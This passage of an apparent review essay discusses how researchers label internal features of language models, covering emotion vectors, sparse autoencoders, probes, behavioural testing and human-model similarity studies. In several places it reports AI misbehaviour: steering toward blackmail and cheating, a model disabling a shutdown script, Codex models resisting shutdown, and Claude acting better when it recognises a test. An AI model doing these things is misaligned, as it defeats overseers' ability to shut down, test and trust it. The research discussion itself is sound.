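Each of these tests needs an expected result, and the expectations come from how people react and behave. Fear should rise with the dose of a painkiller because a person would be alarmed. Desperation should lead to blackmail because desperate people do things they would otherwise refuse. Nobody has an independent account of what fear would be in a language model, so a causal-role theorist can only say which causes and effects "fear" requires by describing human fear. The theory therefore reduces the part that shared reactions play in choosing a label, but doesn't remove it.

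The tests could still have failed, because the researchers built the vectors from stories about things like rejected manuscripts and noisy neighbours, which didn't guarantee any effect on how a model writes programs. Their success is good evidence that the vectors play some of the role that emotion words describe, but weaker evidence for the exact words. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector activated when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. "Urgent" or "running out of options" would describe that case about as well, and would also lead us to expect more cheating on impossible tasks.

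The vectors lack other parts of an emotion's causal role. Someone who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment. They don't persistently track the emotion of any one character, including Claude. The team found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. Both worked the same way whether the speakers were a user and Claude or "Person 1" and "Person 2".

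They also trained a probe to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else. Given 15 emotions to choose from, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time on new examples of the same kinds, compared with 7% for guessing. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. It had probably learned quirks of its training data. A lasting emotional state might still exist in a form the probe couldn't detect, or the model might retrieve emotions from earlier in the conversation when needed.

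Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these influence its behaviour. They call the result "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. The conclusion about concepts is well supported. "Claude is desperate" is a stronger claim, and a high reading doesn't establish it, for the reason Chalmers gives about "kill" and "humans". The reading shows that the concept is active, but not whether the model is applying it to itself, the user or someone in a story. The team suggests that persistence may be the wrong requirement for a transformer, which can retrieve earlier information instead of maintaining it. They may be right, but dropping the requirement changes what "emotion" means.

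### Selective features with little effect

In the emotion study, the vectors that correlated best with preferences also influenced them most. Other work suggests that researchers can't rely on this. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the last word and found, for each of 16 names, a feature that fired strongly when that name was the answer and weakly when it was the other name:

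selectivity ratio = average firing when the name is the answer ÷ average firing when it is the other name

By the usual standard of labelling, each of these features means something like "the recipient is Mary". When Munigety switched off one feature, the model's preference for the right name fell by about 0.7 logits on average, from nearly 3.8. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. With fifteen switched off at once, the model still gave the right answer 98% of the time.

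Among the ten most selective features, more selective features tended to have smaller effects (r = −0.56). The feature for "Sid" had a selectivity ratio of 321 and an effect of 0.34, while the feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. But with only ten features, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The feature for "Dan" also doesn't fit the pattern, since it has the lowest ratio (5) but an effect of just 0.41. The ratio can also become enormous simply because a feature hardly fires for the other name. The study gives good reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of importance, but it provides little evidence that selective features generally matter less.

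A model may use a feature even if removing it has little effect. GPT-2 has more than one way of producing the right name, so when researchers remove one, the others may compensate. Steering, as in the emotion study, adds a signal instead of removing one, and can have a large effect where removal has almost none.

This objection counts against labels that rest only on when a feature fires. A causal-role theorist can accept it, since the theory has always included how a feature is used as well as when it fires. Another of Munigety's results is harder for the theory to accommodate. When the sentences were reworded ("it was Tom who handed a book to"), the ten features fired almost as strongly as before and still distinguished the names perfectly. But the average effect of switching one off fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A developer could still use these features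 to monitor which name the model was about to produce, though not to control it. A theorist who thinks use helps to fix meaning would have to say either that the "Sid" feature means less in the new sentence or that only the original wording counts as normal, which again raises Fodor's question of what makes conditions normal.

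## The view that behaviour comes first

Munigety had to reword a sentence to discover that the "Sid" feature loses most of its influence in the new version. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research on mental states in language models includes far too little variation of this kind. They want researchers to start with what a model does across many situations and fit internal measurements into that picture. Their practical aims are to know when to trust a model, how to steer it, what it will do next, and what, if anything, people owe it.

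### Checklists for mental states

Friedman and Duede call the method they criticise "Common-Sense Methodology". In this method, a researcher picks an internal state, such as a direction in a model's activations, and compares it with lists of what beliefs, desires and intentions typically do. If the state fits exactly one list, the researcher concludes that it is a mental state of that kind.

Friedman and Duede use Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They take their conditions for desire from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The state must have content and effects, and the system must tend to act in ways that would bring about that content if its beliefs were true. The philosopher Iwan Williams has a longer list for intention. An intention has the function of making the world fit its content, can concern the distant future, and can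 be abstract enough to carry out in several ways. It also involves commitment, so a person who has formed one stops deliberating, and it plays a part in larger plans.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state can pass one of these lists and still be something else.

### Belief and acceptance

In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do. Suppose a builder thinks a job will take four weeks but signs a contract for six, because finishing late carries a penalty. She books workers and orders materials as if the job will take six weeks, but if a friend asks how long it will really take, she says four. Her belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while what she accepts depends on what is at stake.

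Suppose a user tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that a backup has finished, and the agent deletes the original files. A probe for truth gives a high reading on "the backup has finished". Even with this reading, the agent may believe the claim or may only be going along with the user. Friedman and Duede point out that accepted claims, like beliefs, influence what a system does, occur across many subjects and have to be fairly coherent.

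One could test whether a person believes a claim or only accepts it by changing the stakes or the evidence. Researchers could do the same with the agent. They could tell it that the files are irreplaceable, without telling it anything new about the backup. If it then stops treating the backup as finished, it probably only accepted the claim. They could also show it a log with an error message, which should weaken a belief. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this, and that designing suitable training data would be a research project in itself.

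This is a good argument against relying on a probe reading from one kind of situation, but a weaker one against probes in general, because researchers can repeat the reading each time they change the stakes or the evidence.

### A firm intention with a fallback

Williams applied his list to experiments in which a model writes a rhyming couplet. The model had features for the word it would end on, such as "hat", before it reached the end of the line. But an alternative, "cat", also influenced how it wrote the line. Williams took this as evidence against commitment and concluded that if these features are intentions, they differ from ours.

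Friedman and Duede reply that people with firm intentions also keep a backup plan. Someone who has firmly decided to take the train may still choose a station near a bus stop in case the train is cancelled, so the bus affects how she carries out her plan. The influence of "cat" is therefore consistent with a model that hasn't decided, and with one that has decided on "hat" but is keeping an alternative open.

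Researchers could also vary the situation by giving the model a slight reason to use "cat" halfway through the line, for instance by having the user mention a pet. A model that had already selected "hat" should usually keep it, switching only if "hat" became unusable, while a model that had not yet selected a word should be more likely to use "cat".

### Four ways to vary a model's situation

An animal's behaviour depends on its environment. Friedman and Duede suggest that a language model's environment is the conversation, broadly understood, and they name four things about it that researchers can change. In the backup example, these would be:

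- Training and standing instructions. Researchers could compare versions of the model with different fine-tuning, or tell it to verify every claim a user makes.
- The prompt. The user could ask whether the backup has finished instead of asserting it, or mention it last instead of first.
- Tools. Researchers could give the agent a way to inspect the backup and see whether it uses it.
- Conversation history. The user could have been wrong about two earlier backups, or the agent could have lost that part of the conversation.

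Friedman and Duede illustrate what this approach can find with a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which kind of cutlery to use. The models then debated the question, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions and choices, both the stated views and the choices had shifted significantly.

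A developer can use this result without deciding whether the models had beliefs, and Friedman and Duede are content to leave that question open. Such experiments are only a start for anyone who wants to know whether "belief" is the right label for a feature, because they need an answer to that question.

Friedman and Duede also want tests to be severe, a standard they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed had it been false. Asking an agent to repeat that the backup has finished is not a severe test of belief, because an agent that merely accepted the claim would repeat it too. They concede that results from one situation may not hold in another and that progress will therefore be slow, but they regard this as appropriate caution.

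### What researchers missed in electric fish

The precedent for this argument comes from neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues objected that their field was investing in ever better tools for recording and manipulating neurons while treating behaviour as an afterthought. One of their examples is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by producing an electric field and sensing how they distort it.

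When two of these fish discharge at the same frequency, they jam each other's sense of location, so they shift their frequencies apart. Researchers learned to trigger this response in a tank by recording a fish's own field, changing its frequency slightly and playing it back. This precise control over the behaviour let Walter Heiligenberg trace the circuit from the incoming signal to the fish's response. Krakauer and colleagues call the result perhaps the most complete understanding of such a circuit in any vertebrate.

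After that, researchers typically studied the fish by distorting the field across the whole body. The fish interpret such wide distortions as communication from other fish, whereas prey distort only a small patch of the field. This became fully clear only when researchers tracked the fish hunting in three dimensions and computed the signals that reached the brain during a capture. They then applied small, local distortions like those from prey and found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processed these differently from the wide ones.

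The earlier researchers had measured a real circuit accurately, but the signals they used could not have revealed the filter. Similarly, a researcher who tests a feature only on sentences about Mary and Tom in a shop may describe it correctly for those sentences and miss what it does in a long conversation. Watching the fish hunt didn't reveal the filter either, but it showed researchers which signals to use when they went back to the brain. Krakauer and colleagues accept that behavioural work supplies the hypotheses and neural interventions test what causes what.

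"Mirror neurons" in monkeys fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Many researchers concluded that the monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that no separate behavioural test had shown that the monkey understood anything, so these researchers were treating an interpretation as a result. A feature labelled "deception" because it fires on stories about liars is open to the same objection.

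### Whether internal findings are necessary or sufficient

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make a stronger claim. They treat correct answers to complex questions as good evidence of reasoning, though not conclusive, even when the model shows no steps. For example, they ask Claude how many outcomes are possible in a race between four people if exactly two of them tie. Claude correctly answers 36, since there are 6 ways to choose the pair and 6 ways to order the pair and the two others. They also argue that detecting an internal representation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for attributing a mental state, in reply to a sceptic who might object that the model contains only linear algebra.

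Cappelen and Dever use an example from grammar to argue that a system can follow a rule even if the processes that produce its behaviour don't apply it. Linguists describe languages with complicated rules that ordinary speakers can't report. Imagine that one part of a speaker's brain, a "Chomsky module", stores these rules, but she doesn't use it when she talks. She assembles sentences from remembered phrases and rough shortcuts, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. A scientist who watched her brain as she spoke would find only shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever hold that she is still following the rules, because they shaped the shortcuts and set the standard for her sentences. The corrections could even come from outside her head, from a linguist or the practice of her community. A model might likewise follow a rule of logic because of how people trained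 it, even if no part of it applies the rule.

Cappelen and Dever argue that internal detection isn't sufficient. They consider a picture that researchers have generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The picture looks like a dog's snout, so the researchers call the neuron a snout detector. But the picture is only an arrangement of pixels, and something about the system would have to make it a picture of a snout. Cappelen and Dever compare this with discovering that whenever you think about Aristotle, neurons light up in the shape of Argentina. The shape wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

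The second argument works well against labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. It is weaker against the experiment that swapped a "Texas" feature for a "California" one, because the label predicted an effect. Cappelen and Dever could reply that inferring content from effects still requires a philosophical theory. They accept that such a theory, combined with internal data, might support conclusions about content.

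The first argument shows that failing to find a mechanism doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning. But whether a model applies a rule or relies on shortcuts matters a great deal for predicting its behaviour, because shortcuts can fail on unusual inputs. This may be why models trained on addition failed on longer numbers. Knowing that a model relies on shortcuts is therefore important to a developer, whether or not the model also counts as following the rule.

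### Judging a label by what it helps people do

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a more practical standard in late 2025. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now tests its ideas on tasks with measurable results, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and it tries the simplest methods first.

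The team compares two pieces of evidence about "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested. The first is an SAE feature that has some causal effect and fires on passages that suggest that label. The second is that steering with a vector made from prompts about testing makes the model blackmail people more often. The team considers the second much better evidence, because anyone can check a change in behaviour without relying on interpretability concepts.

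The team adopted this standard partly because its work on SAEs had been disappointing. It had spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations, which revealed little about how useful they were. It had also expected probes built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't.

In another case, the team needed no internal measurements. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning, in which the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. By the practical standard, "confused about priorities" is a better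 description than "self-preservation", because the team could use it to work out what to change. That description may not fit every model, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

A useful label can still be wrong. The team asks whether a vector labelled "evaluation awareness" might instead track whether a scenario is fictional. Both labels could lead to the same successful intervention in a laboratory but to different predictions about a real user who asks for help with a novel. The team also warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception.

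One commenter on the post raised a different objection, that judging research by its expected payoff discourages important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many interpretability researchers already do.

### Hendrycks's case against mechanistic interpretability

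Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that reverse-engineering models is worth much. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. In such complex systems, the important patterns appear only at a higher level.

They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would compress an advanced model too much to capture everything it does. The model's weights take up terabytes and such an explanation takes up less than a kilobyte, so it would be at least a billion times shorter. If it did capture what the model does, one could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, and those are often the dangerous ones.

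Hendrycks and Hiscott support this by citing disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed a single task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent".

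Later work, including Anthropic's use of steering and natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, has made that verdict outdated. The argument from compression also applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. A label for one feature can be accurate about that feature even though it leaves out nearly everything the model does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers read and change patterns of activity across many neurons, such as the directions found with probes and used for steering. They object to using neurons and circuits as the unit of explanation, but they don't prefer behavioural evidence to internal evidence. They would probably count much of the recent progress in steering as support for their approach.

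### What behaviour leaves undecided

Barn owls and gerbils can both locate a sound in the dark from the difference between what their two ears receive. Krakauer and colleagues report that the two animals' brains use different algorithms to do this, and present it as a reason not to expect neural facts alone to explain behaviour. The finding is an equally good reason to doubt that behaviour alone can reveal the mechanism, because someone who saw only that both animals turned towards the sound could not have told the algorithms apart.

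The same difficulty affects the proposed test for belief and acceptance. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the backup has finished, and checking takes 1 unit of effort. If losing the files would be as bad as spending 10 units, the expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so checking isn't worthwhile. If losing them would be as bad as spending 1,000 units, the expected loss is 50, and the agent should check. Its behaviour changes with the stakes although its belief stays the same. To distinguish this from acceptance, researchers would need a measure of the agent's confidence that doesn't rely on what it does with the files. They could ask it, but its answer might also depend on the stakes. An internal reading that stayed steady as the stakes rose would be useful additional evidence.

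A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The steering could have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Google DeepMind's team doubts this. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests must allow for models that act strategically when observed. Testing a model on more varied conversations won't solve this if it recognises all of them as tests.

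Internal access also gives researchers evidence that they can't get about people. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein, who say that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" even though behavioural evidence about them is more limited than for humans. "Perfect" is too strong, because researchers can read every number in a model without knowing what it represents. But they can run a model twice on the same input and change only one internal state between runs, which nobody can do with a person.

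Psychology offers a precedent against putting behaviour first. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, recall that behaviourists in the 1950s tried to explain people entirely through stimuli and responses. This approach failed to account for language learning, problem-solving and working memory, so psychologists turned to mental representations. Davies and Khakzar see an opportunity for a similar shift in AI research, but they consider behavioural and mechanistic work complementary. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue like Friedman and Duede for attention to the whole system. They think safety requires understanding how a trained system functions as a whole, and that mechanistic interpretability is the way to gain that understanding.

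### Where behaviour-first authors use internal tools

Friedman and Duede propose combining mechanistic tools with severe behavioural tests, so they are not behaviourists of the old kind. They expect work on internal states to produce important results, but not the largest part of the explanation. They say this separates them from Cappelen and Dever, but the difference is smaller than it sounds, because Cappelen and Dever also think that mechanistic findings can be interesting in themselves and may help people get the behaviour they want from a model.

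Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes one way to combine the two (the term "triangulation" here is unrelated to Davidson's triangle). Researchers would accept a claim that some part of a model produces a behaviour only if it passes three tests. Disabling the part must weaken the behaviour. Copying its activations from a run on another input must transfer the behaviour. Both effects must remain stable when researchers change the input's language, script or style but keep its meaning. A mechanism may use somewhat different parts of the model in French and in German, as long as they do the same job.

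Munigety's "Sid" feature would probably fail the last of these tests, since rewording the sentence removed most of its effect.

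## Do people and models sort things alike?

The five views first disagree about whether people and models find the same things alike, which experiments can measure. If Wittgenstein and Quine are right, human labels depend on whether they do. Huh and colleagues expect agreement, because people and models learn from the same world, while Hewitt and colleagues expect differences that grow as models improve. Psychologists have long used tasks to study how people sort things, and researchers now give the same tasks to models.

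### How researchers compare two ways of sorting

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. The third item changes which similarities count. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which belong together as food when grouped with a table. If the third item is wine, milk may pair with the wine, leaving the tomato as the odd one out. Random guesses match another person's choice a third of the time.

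Researchers can ask a chatbot which of three objects is the odd one out. For a network that only turns pictures into activations, they calculate the choice. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) multiplies the activations of two objects entry by entry, adds the products, and treats the pair with the highest total as the most alike. Suppose a dog's activation is (3, 1), a wolf's is (2, 2) and a car's is (0, 3). The total is 8 for dog and wolf, 6 for wolf and car, and 3 for dog and car, so the car is the odd one out.

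Participants can also rate how alike two things are, say from 1 to 7. Either method produces a similarity matrix, which is a table with a score for every pair. Researchers compare two matrices by calculating the correlation between their scores. Here is an invented example with three items:

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Pasta and roses | 2 | 3 | 5 |
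| Noodles and roses | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Model A rates every pair one point higher than the person does, so the correlation is 1. Model B rates pasta almost as similar to roses as to noodles, yet its correlation with the person is 0.79. All three would pick roses as the odd one out. A model can therefore score well on either measure despite a strange judgement like Model B's. A poor score doesn't rule out agreement either, since two sorters may both consider colour and use but weight them differently.

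### Everyday objects

These comparisons usually use THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. It yields about 1.06 billion possible triplets, of which people have judged 4.7 million. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues put the same 4.7 million triplets to OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Gemini received photographs, as the people had. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received the objects' names and short descriptions.

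The team then tried to find what the choices were based on. A program gave every object a score on each of 66 dimensions and adjusted the scores until they predicted which object a participant would reject. An almond scores high mainly on a dimension for food, and a satellite on dimensions for electronics and flying. Researchers named the dimensions afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest scores, much as they label the features of a sparse autoencoder.

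They found that a single label clearly explained 60 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 57 of Gemini's, and 62 of those from people's choices. But only 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. So at least 29 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 15 of Gemini's were easy to name but had no close counterpart in the way people sorted. Researchers can therefore readily find a label for a pattern that people don't sort by.

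Some of the mismatches are mild. ChatGPT had separate dimensions for fruit and vegetables, and for livestock and wild animals, where people's choices reflected broader groups. Gemini had an insect dimension that combined two human ones, "animal-related" and "disgusting". The mismatch over colour was larger, because people sometimes grouped things that were red or black, and neither model had a dimension for either colour. The test partly explains this for ChatGPT, which was given descriptions of objects, and these need not mention colour. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the particular photographs brought language models closer to people. Gemini lacked the colour dimensions even though it was given the photographs.

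The dimensions people sort by aren't tidy either. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for them such as "wood-related or brown" and "coarse pattern or many things". Most wooden things are brown, so even millions of choices didn't show whether people were grouping by material or colour.

Both models in the study are now old, but *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a later model, Meta's LLaMA3-70B. The model's representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices less well than agreement among people would allow, and they differed from people's on visual dimensions.

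Researchers label a model's activations, but most of these results concern its answers. Du and colleagues compared the two in two open models. The similarity matrix from Llama 3.1's answers correlated at only 0.55 with the one from its activations, and for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL the figure was 0.38. Qwen's answers also matched people's judgements much better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42). This gap is not surprising, because the activations came from the part of the model that processes images, which runs before the language part. But it shows that a model can answer like a person while one of its layers groups things quite differently, so a researcher who labels features in that layer can't rely on the model's answers.

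### Smell, touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) covered about 4,442 words, including abstract ones. People had already rated these words on 18 qualities in two large surveys. Seven of the qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how easily one can picture what it stands for, did not directly concern the senses or the body. Six were sensory, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling, and five concerned movement, such as how much one experiences it by using the torso. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same instructions that people had received.

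The researchers' benchmark was how well one person's ratings agree with another's. Four models and seven non-sensory qualities gave 28 comparisons, and in 16 of them the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person did. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of the 20 movement comparisons, and all six of those involved GPT-4.

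Xu and colleagues also compared whole similarity matrices, in which pasta is close to noodles because the two have similar ratings on many qualities. The ChatGPT models' correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory qualities than for non-sensory ones, while the Google models' was more than 0.2 lower. For movement, both families' correlations were about 0.2 lower. The models trained on images as well as text did better on visual qualities and, more surprisingly, on touch. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so the images may not explain all of the improvement.

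These results do little to undermine a label like "flower", because a model that misjudges how much people use their torsos around flowers may still apply the word to all and only flowers. The results matter more for labels such as "sour" or "heavy", whose meaning is mostly sensory, and whenever people group things by how they feel or how they are handled.

### Does a model sort the same way in every task?

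If a model groups animals differently when comparing them than when describing them, a label that fits one task might not fit the other. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, found that GPT-3's groupings did differ between tasks. They estimated how similar 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians were to one another from three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two words is closer to a third, and rating pairs. For people, the results of one task accounted for 96%, 84% or 72% of the variation in another, depending on the pair of tasks, even though Belgians had listed the features in Dutch and Americans had done the other tasks in English.

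GPT-3's feature lists and its choices among words matched people's fairly well, but its ratings of pairs did not. Those ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its results on the other two tasks. The test was easier than it looks, because tools and reptiles are so different that anyone who separates the two groups will appear consistent, and people's choices in two of the three tasks showed little structure within each group. GPT-3 is also long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

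Later studies suggest that the task still affects how closely models match people. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) asked Italian speakers and language models to list examples of categories, and found no significant overlap between the two sets of lists. But when the models had to assign people's examples to categories, they were nearly perfect for animals, kitchen items and vehicles, and poor for furnishings, hobbies and stationery. They were also better at naming an example's specific category, such as *abete* (fir), than its broader one, such as *pianta* (plant). For animals, the models and people listed different members of much the same category, so the lists alone would make their categories look more different than they were.

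People and models may also group words by different kinds of relationship. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people sometimes grouped "cat" with "meow" because the two go together in life, while language models grouped it with "rat" because both are animals. The researchers warn that this is based on a few examples.

On some questions, newer models answer more consistently than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) includes questions about values in several wordings. People's answers matched across wordings about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for one of nine models and 100% for the other eight. The models varied more on repeated personality questions. People gave the same answer 73% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen 54%, and Google's Gemma 99%. These questions don't involve sorting, but they show that inconsistency is not a general trait of language models, and that a model can differ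 from people by being too consistent.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports a similar pattern for emotions. Language models reproduce the broad layout of people's emotion concepts but draw sharper boundaries. They place different instances of one emotion closer together than people do, and different emotions further apart. Asking a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't remove the difference. A feature labelled "afraid" may therefore fit clear cases of fear well, but fit less well when people would call someone partly afraid and partly angry.

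### Easy questions that models get wrong

By late 2026, leading models could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they still made mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

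Much of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, will get four in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Kelly and colleagues also built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The result shows that leading models are not fully reliable on simple tasks, which is what the test was meant to check, but it is weak evidence that they group things differently from people.

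*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives better evidence of a systematic difference. It tested 24 models on 522 visual tasks that people solve by intuition and sorted 8,573 failures by cause. About 53% involved something visible in the picture, such as which way an object faces, and 41% involved something the viewer has to infer, such as what is behind an obstacle. Where at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which is more agreement than random errors would produce.

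Models may all fail to see something without having a different concept of it from people. A person who misreads a street sign without her glasses has the same concept of a letter as everyone else. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, found consistent weaknesses in models but notes that the failures alone don't establish their causes. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. This suggests that models often go wrong in what they pick up from the picture rather than in how they classify it.

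### Pictures that fool networks but not people

People and networks can disagree about which pictures are alike, as adversarial images show. To make an adversarial image, someone changes a picture's pixels so slightly that people notice nothing, but the network puts the picture in a different category. For example, a network might classify an altered picture of a dog as a toaster, even though a person still sees the same dog.

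Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, treat such cases as a sign that people and models attach different concepts to the same words. They also cite a network that learned to label snow "wolf" because the photographs of wolves had snow in the background. They argue that researchers have to align a model's concepts with people's before they can hope to align its values.

In these cases, the network may instead be using patterns that distinguish the categories but that people ignore or can't see. Snow did go with wolves in the network's training photographs. Dog fur and wolf fur might also differ in some texture too fine for the eye to see. A network that relied on this texture would classify ordinary photographs correctly, but someone could exploit its rule by making a tiny change to the pixels that erased the texture and reversed its answer. Colin and colleagues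 raise the related possibility that large vision models do well partly because they develop "superhuman features", which work for the task but make little sense to people.

Rane and colleagues point out that networks trained to resist adversarial changes produce clearer maps of which pixels influenced their decisions. They take this as a sign that the networks have become more like people. But the result doesn't show whether the training removed meaningless quirks or real patterns that are invisible to us.

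Both readings give the same practical reason to be cautious about labels. A feature that tracks fine texture may fire on every dog in an ordinary collection of photographs, so the label "dog" will predict it well there. The label will fail on altered pictures, because the feature never depended on what people look for in a dog. The readings differ on whether to call the network's standard defective. A developer who wants predictable labels might train the network not to use texture, but the network would lose some accuracy if the texture carried real information.

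### Are features easier to understand in models that sort as people do?

If labels depend on shared similarities, people should find it easier to interpret the features of a model that sorts things as they do. Colin and colleagues tested this with six image models, the same ones whose features people had described confidently but with little agreement. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model, then illustrated each feature with an artificial image, nine photographs on which it fired strongly, and maps of where it fired in each photograph. A participant then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to fire. The score compares the click with the feature's real map, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

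Colin, Oliver and Serre's shorter report of the same work, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, compares these scores with two measures of agreement with people on odd-one-out triplets. The broad measure uses THINGS objects, mostly of different kinds, and the fine measure uses pictures that differ in small visual details. Chance agreement is 33% for both.

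| Model | Locating features | Broad agreement | Fine agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (trained on category labels) | 86.0 | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| ViT-S (trained on category labels) | 80.3 | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| DINOv3 (trained on images alone) | 80.0 | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 79.7 | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| SigLIP (trained on images and text) | 71.4 | 40.8% | 85.1% |
| DINOv2 (trained on images alone) | 71.0 | 41.9% | 86.8% |

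Across the six models, ease of locating features correlated with broad agreement (0.84, p = 0.04) but not significantly with fine agreement (−0.41, p = 0.42). Colin and colleagues conclude that people understand a model's features better when the model organises the world into the same broad categories as they do, and that matching them on visual detail does not help.

The result matched the prediction, but six models provide little evidence. With so few, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. The full study describes 0.84 as a rank correlation, but the scores in the table give a Pearson correlation of about 0.83 and a rank correlation of only 0.60, largely because CLIP agrees best with people but comes fourth for locating features. With six models, a rank correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.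 On a second set of triplets, the correlation with broad agreement was 0.71, which was not significant (p = 0.11). The team also compared the models on about ten other properties, which made it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance.

The result for fine agreement is weaker still, because all six models score between 83.5% and 87.8%. With so little variation, fine agreement could hardly have predicted anything. It may still matter a great deal in models that don't have fine agreement.

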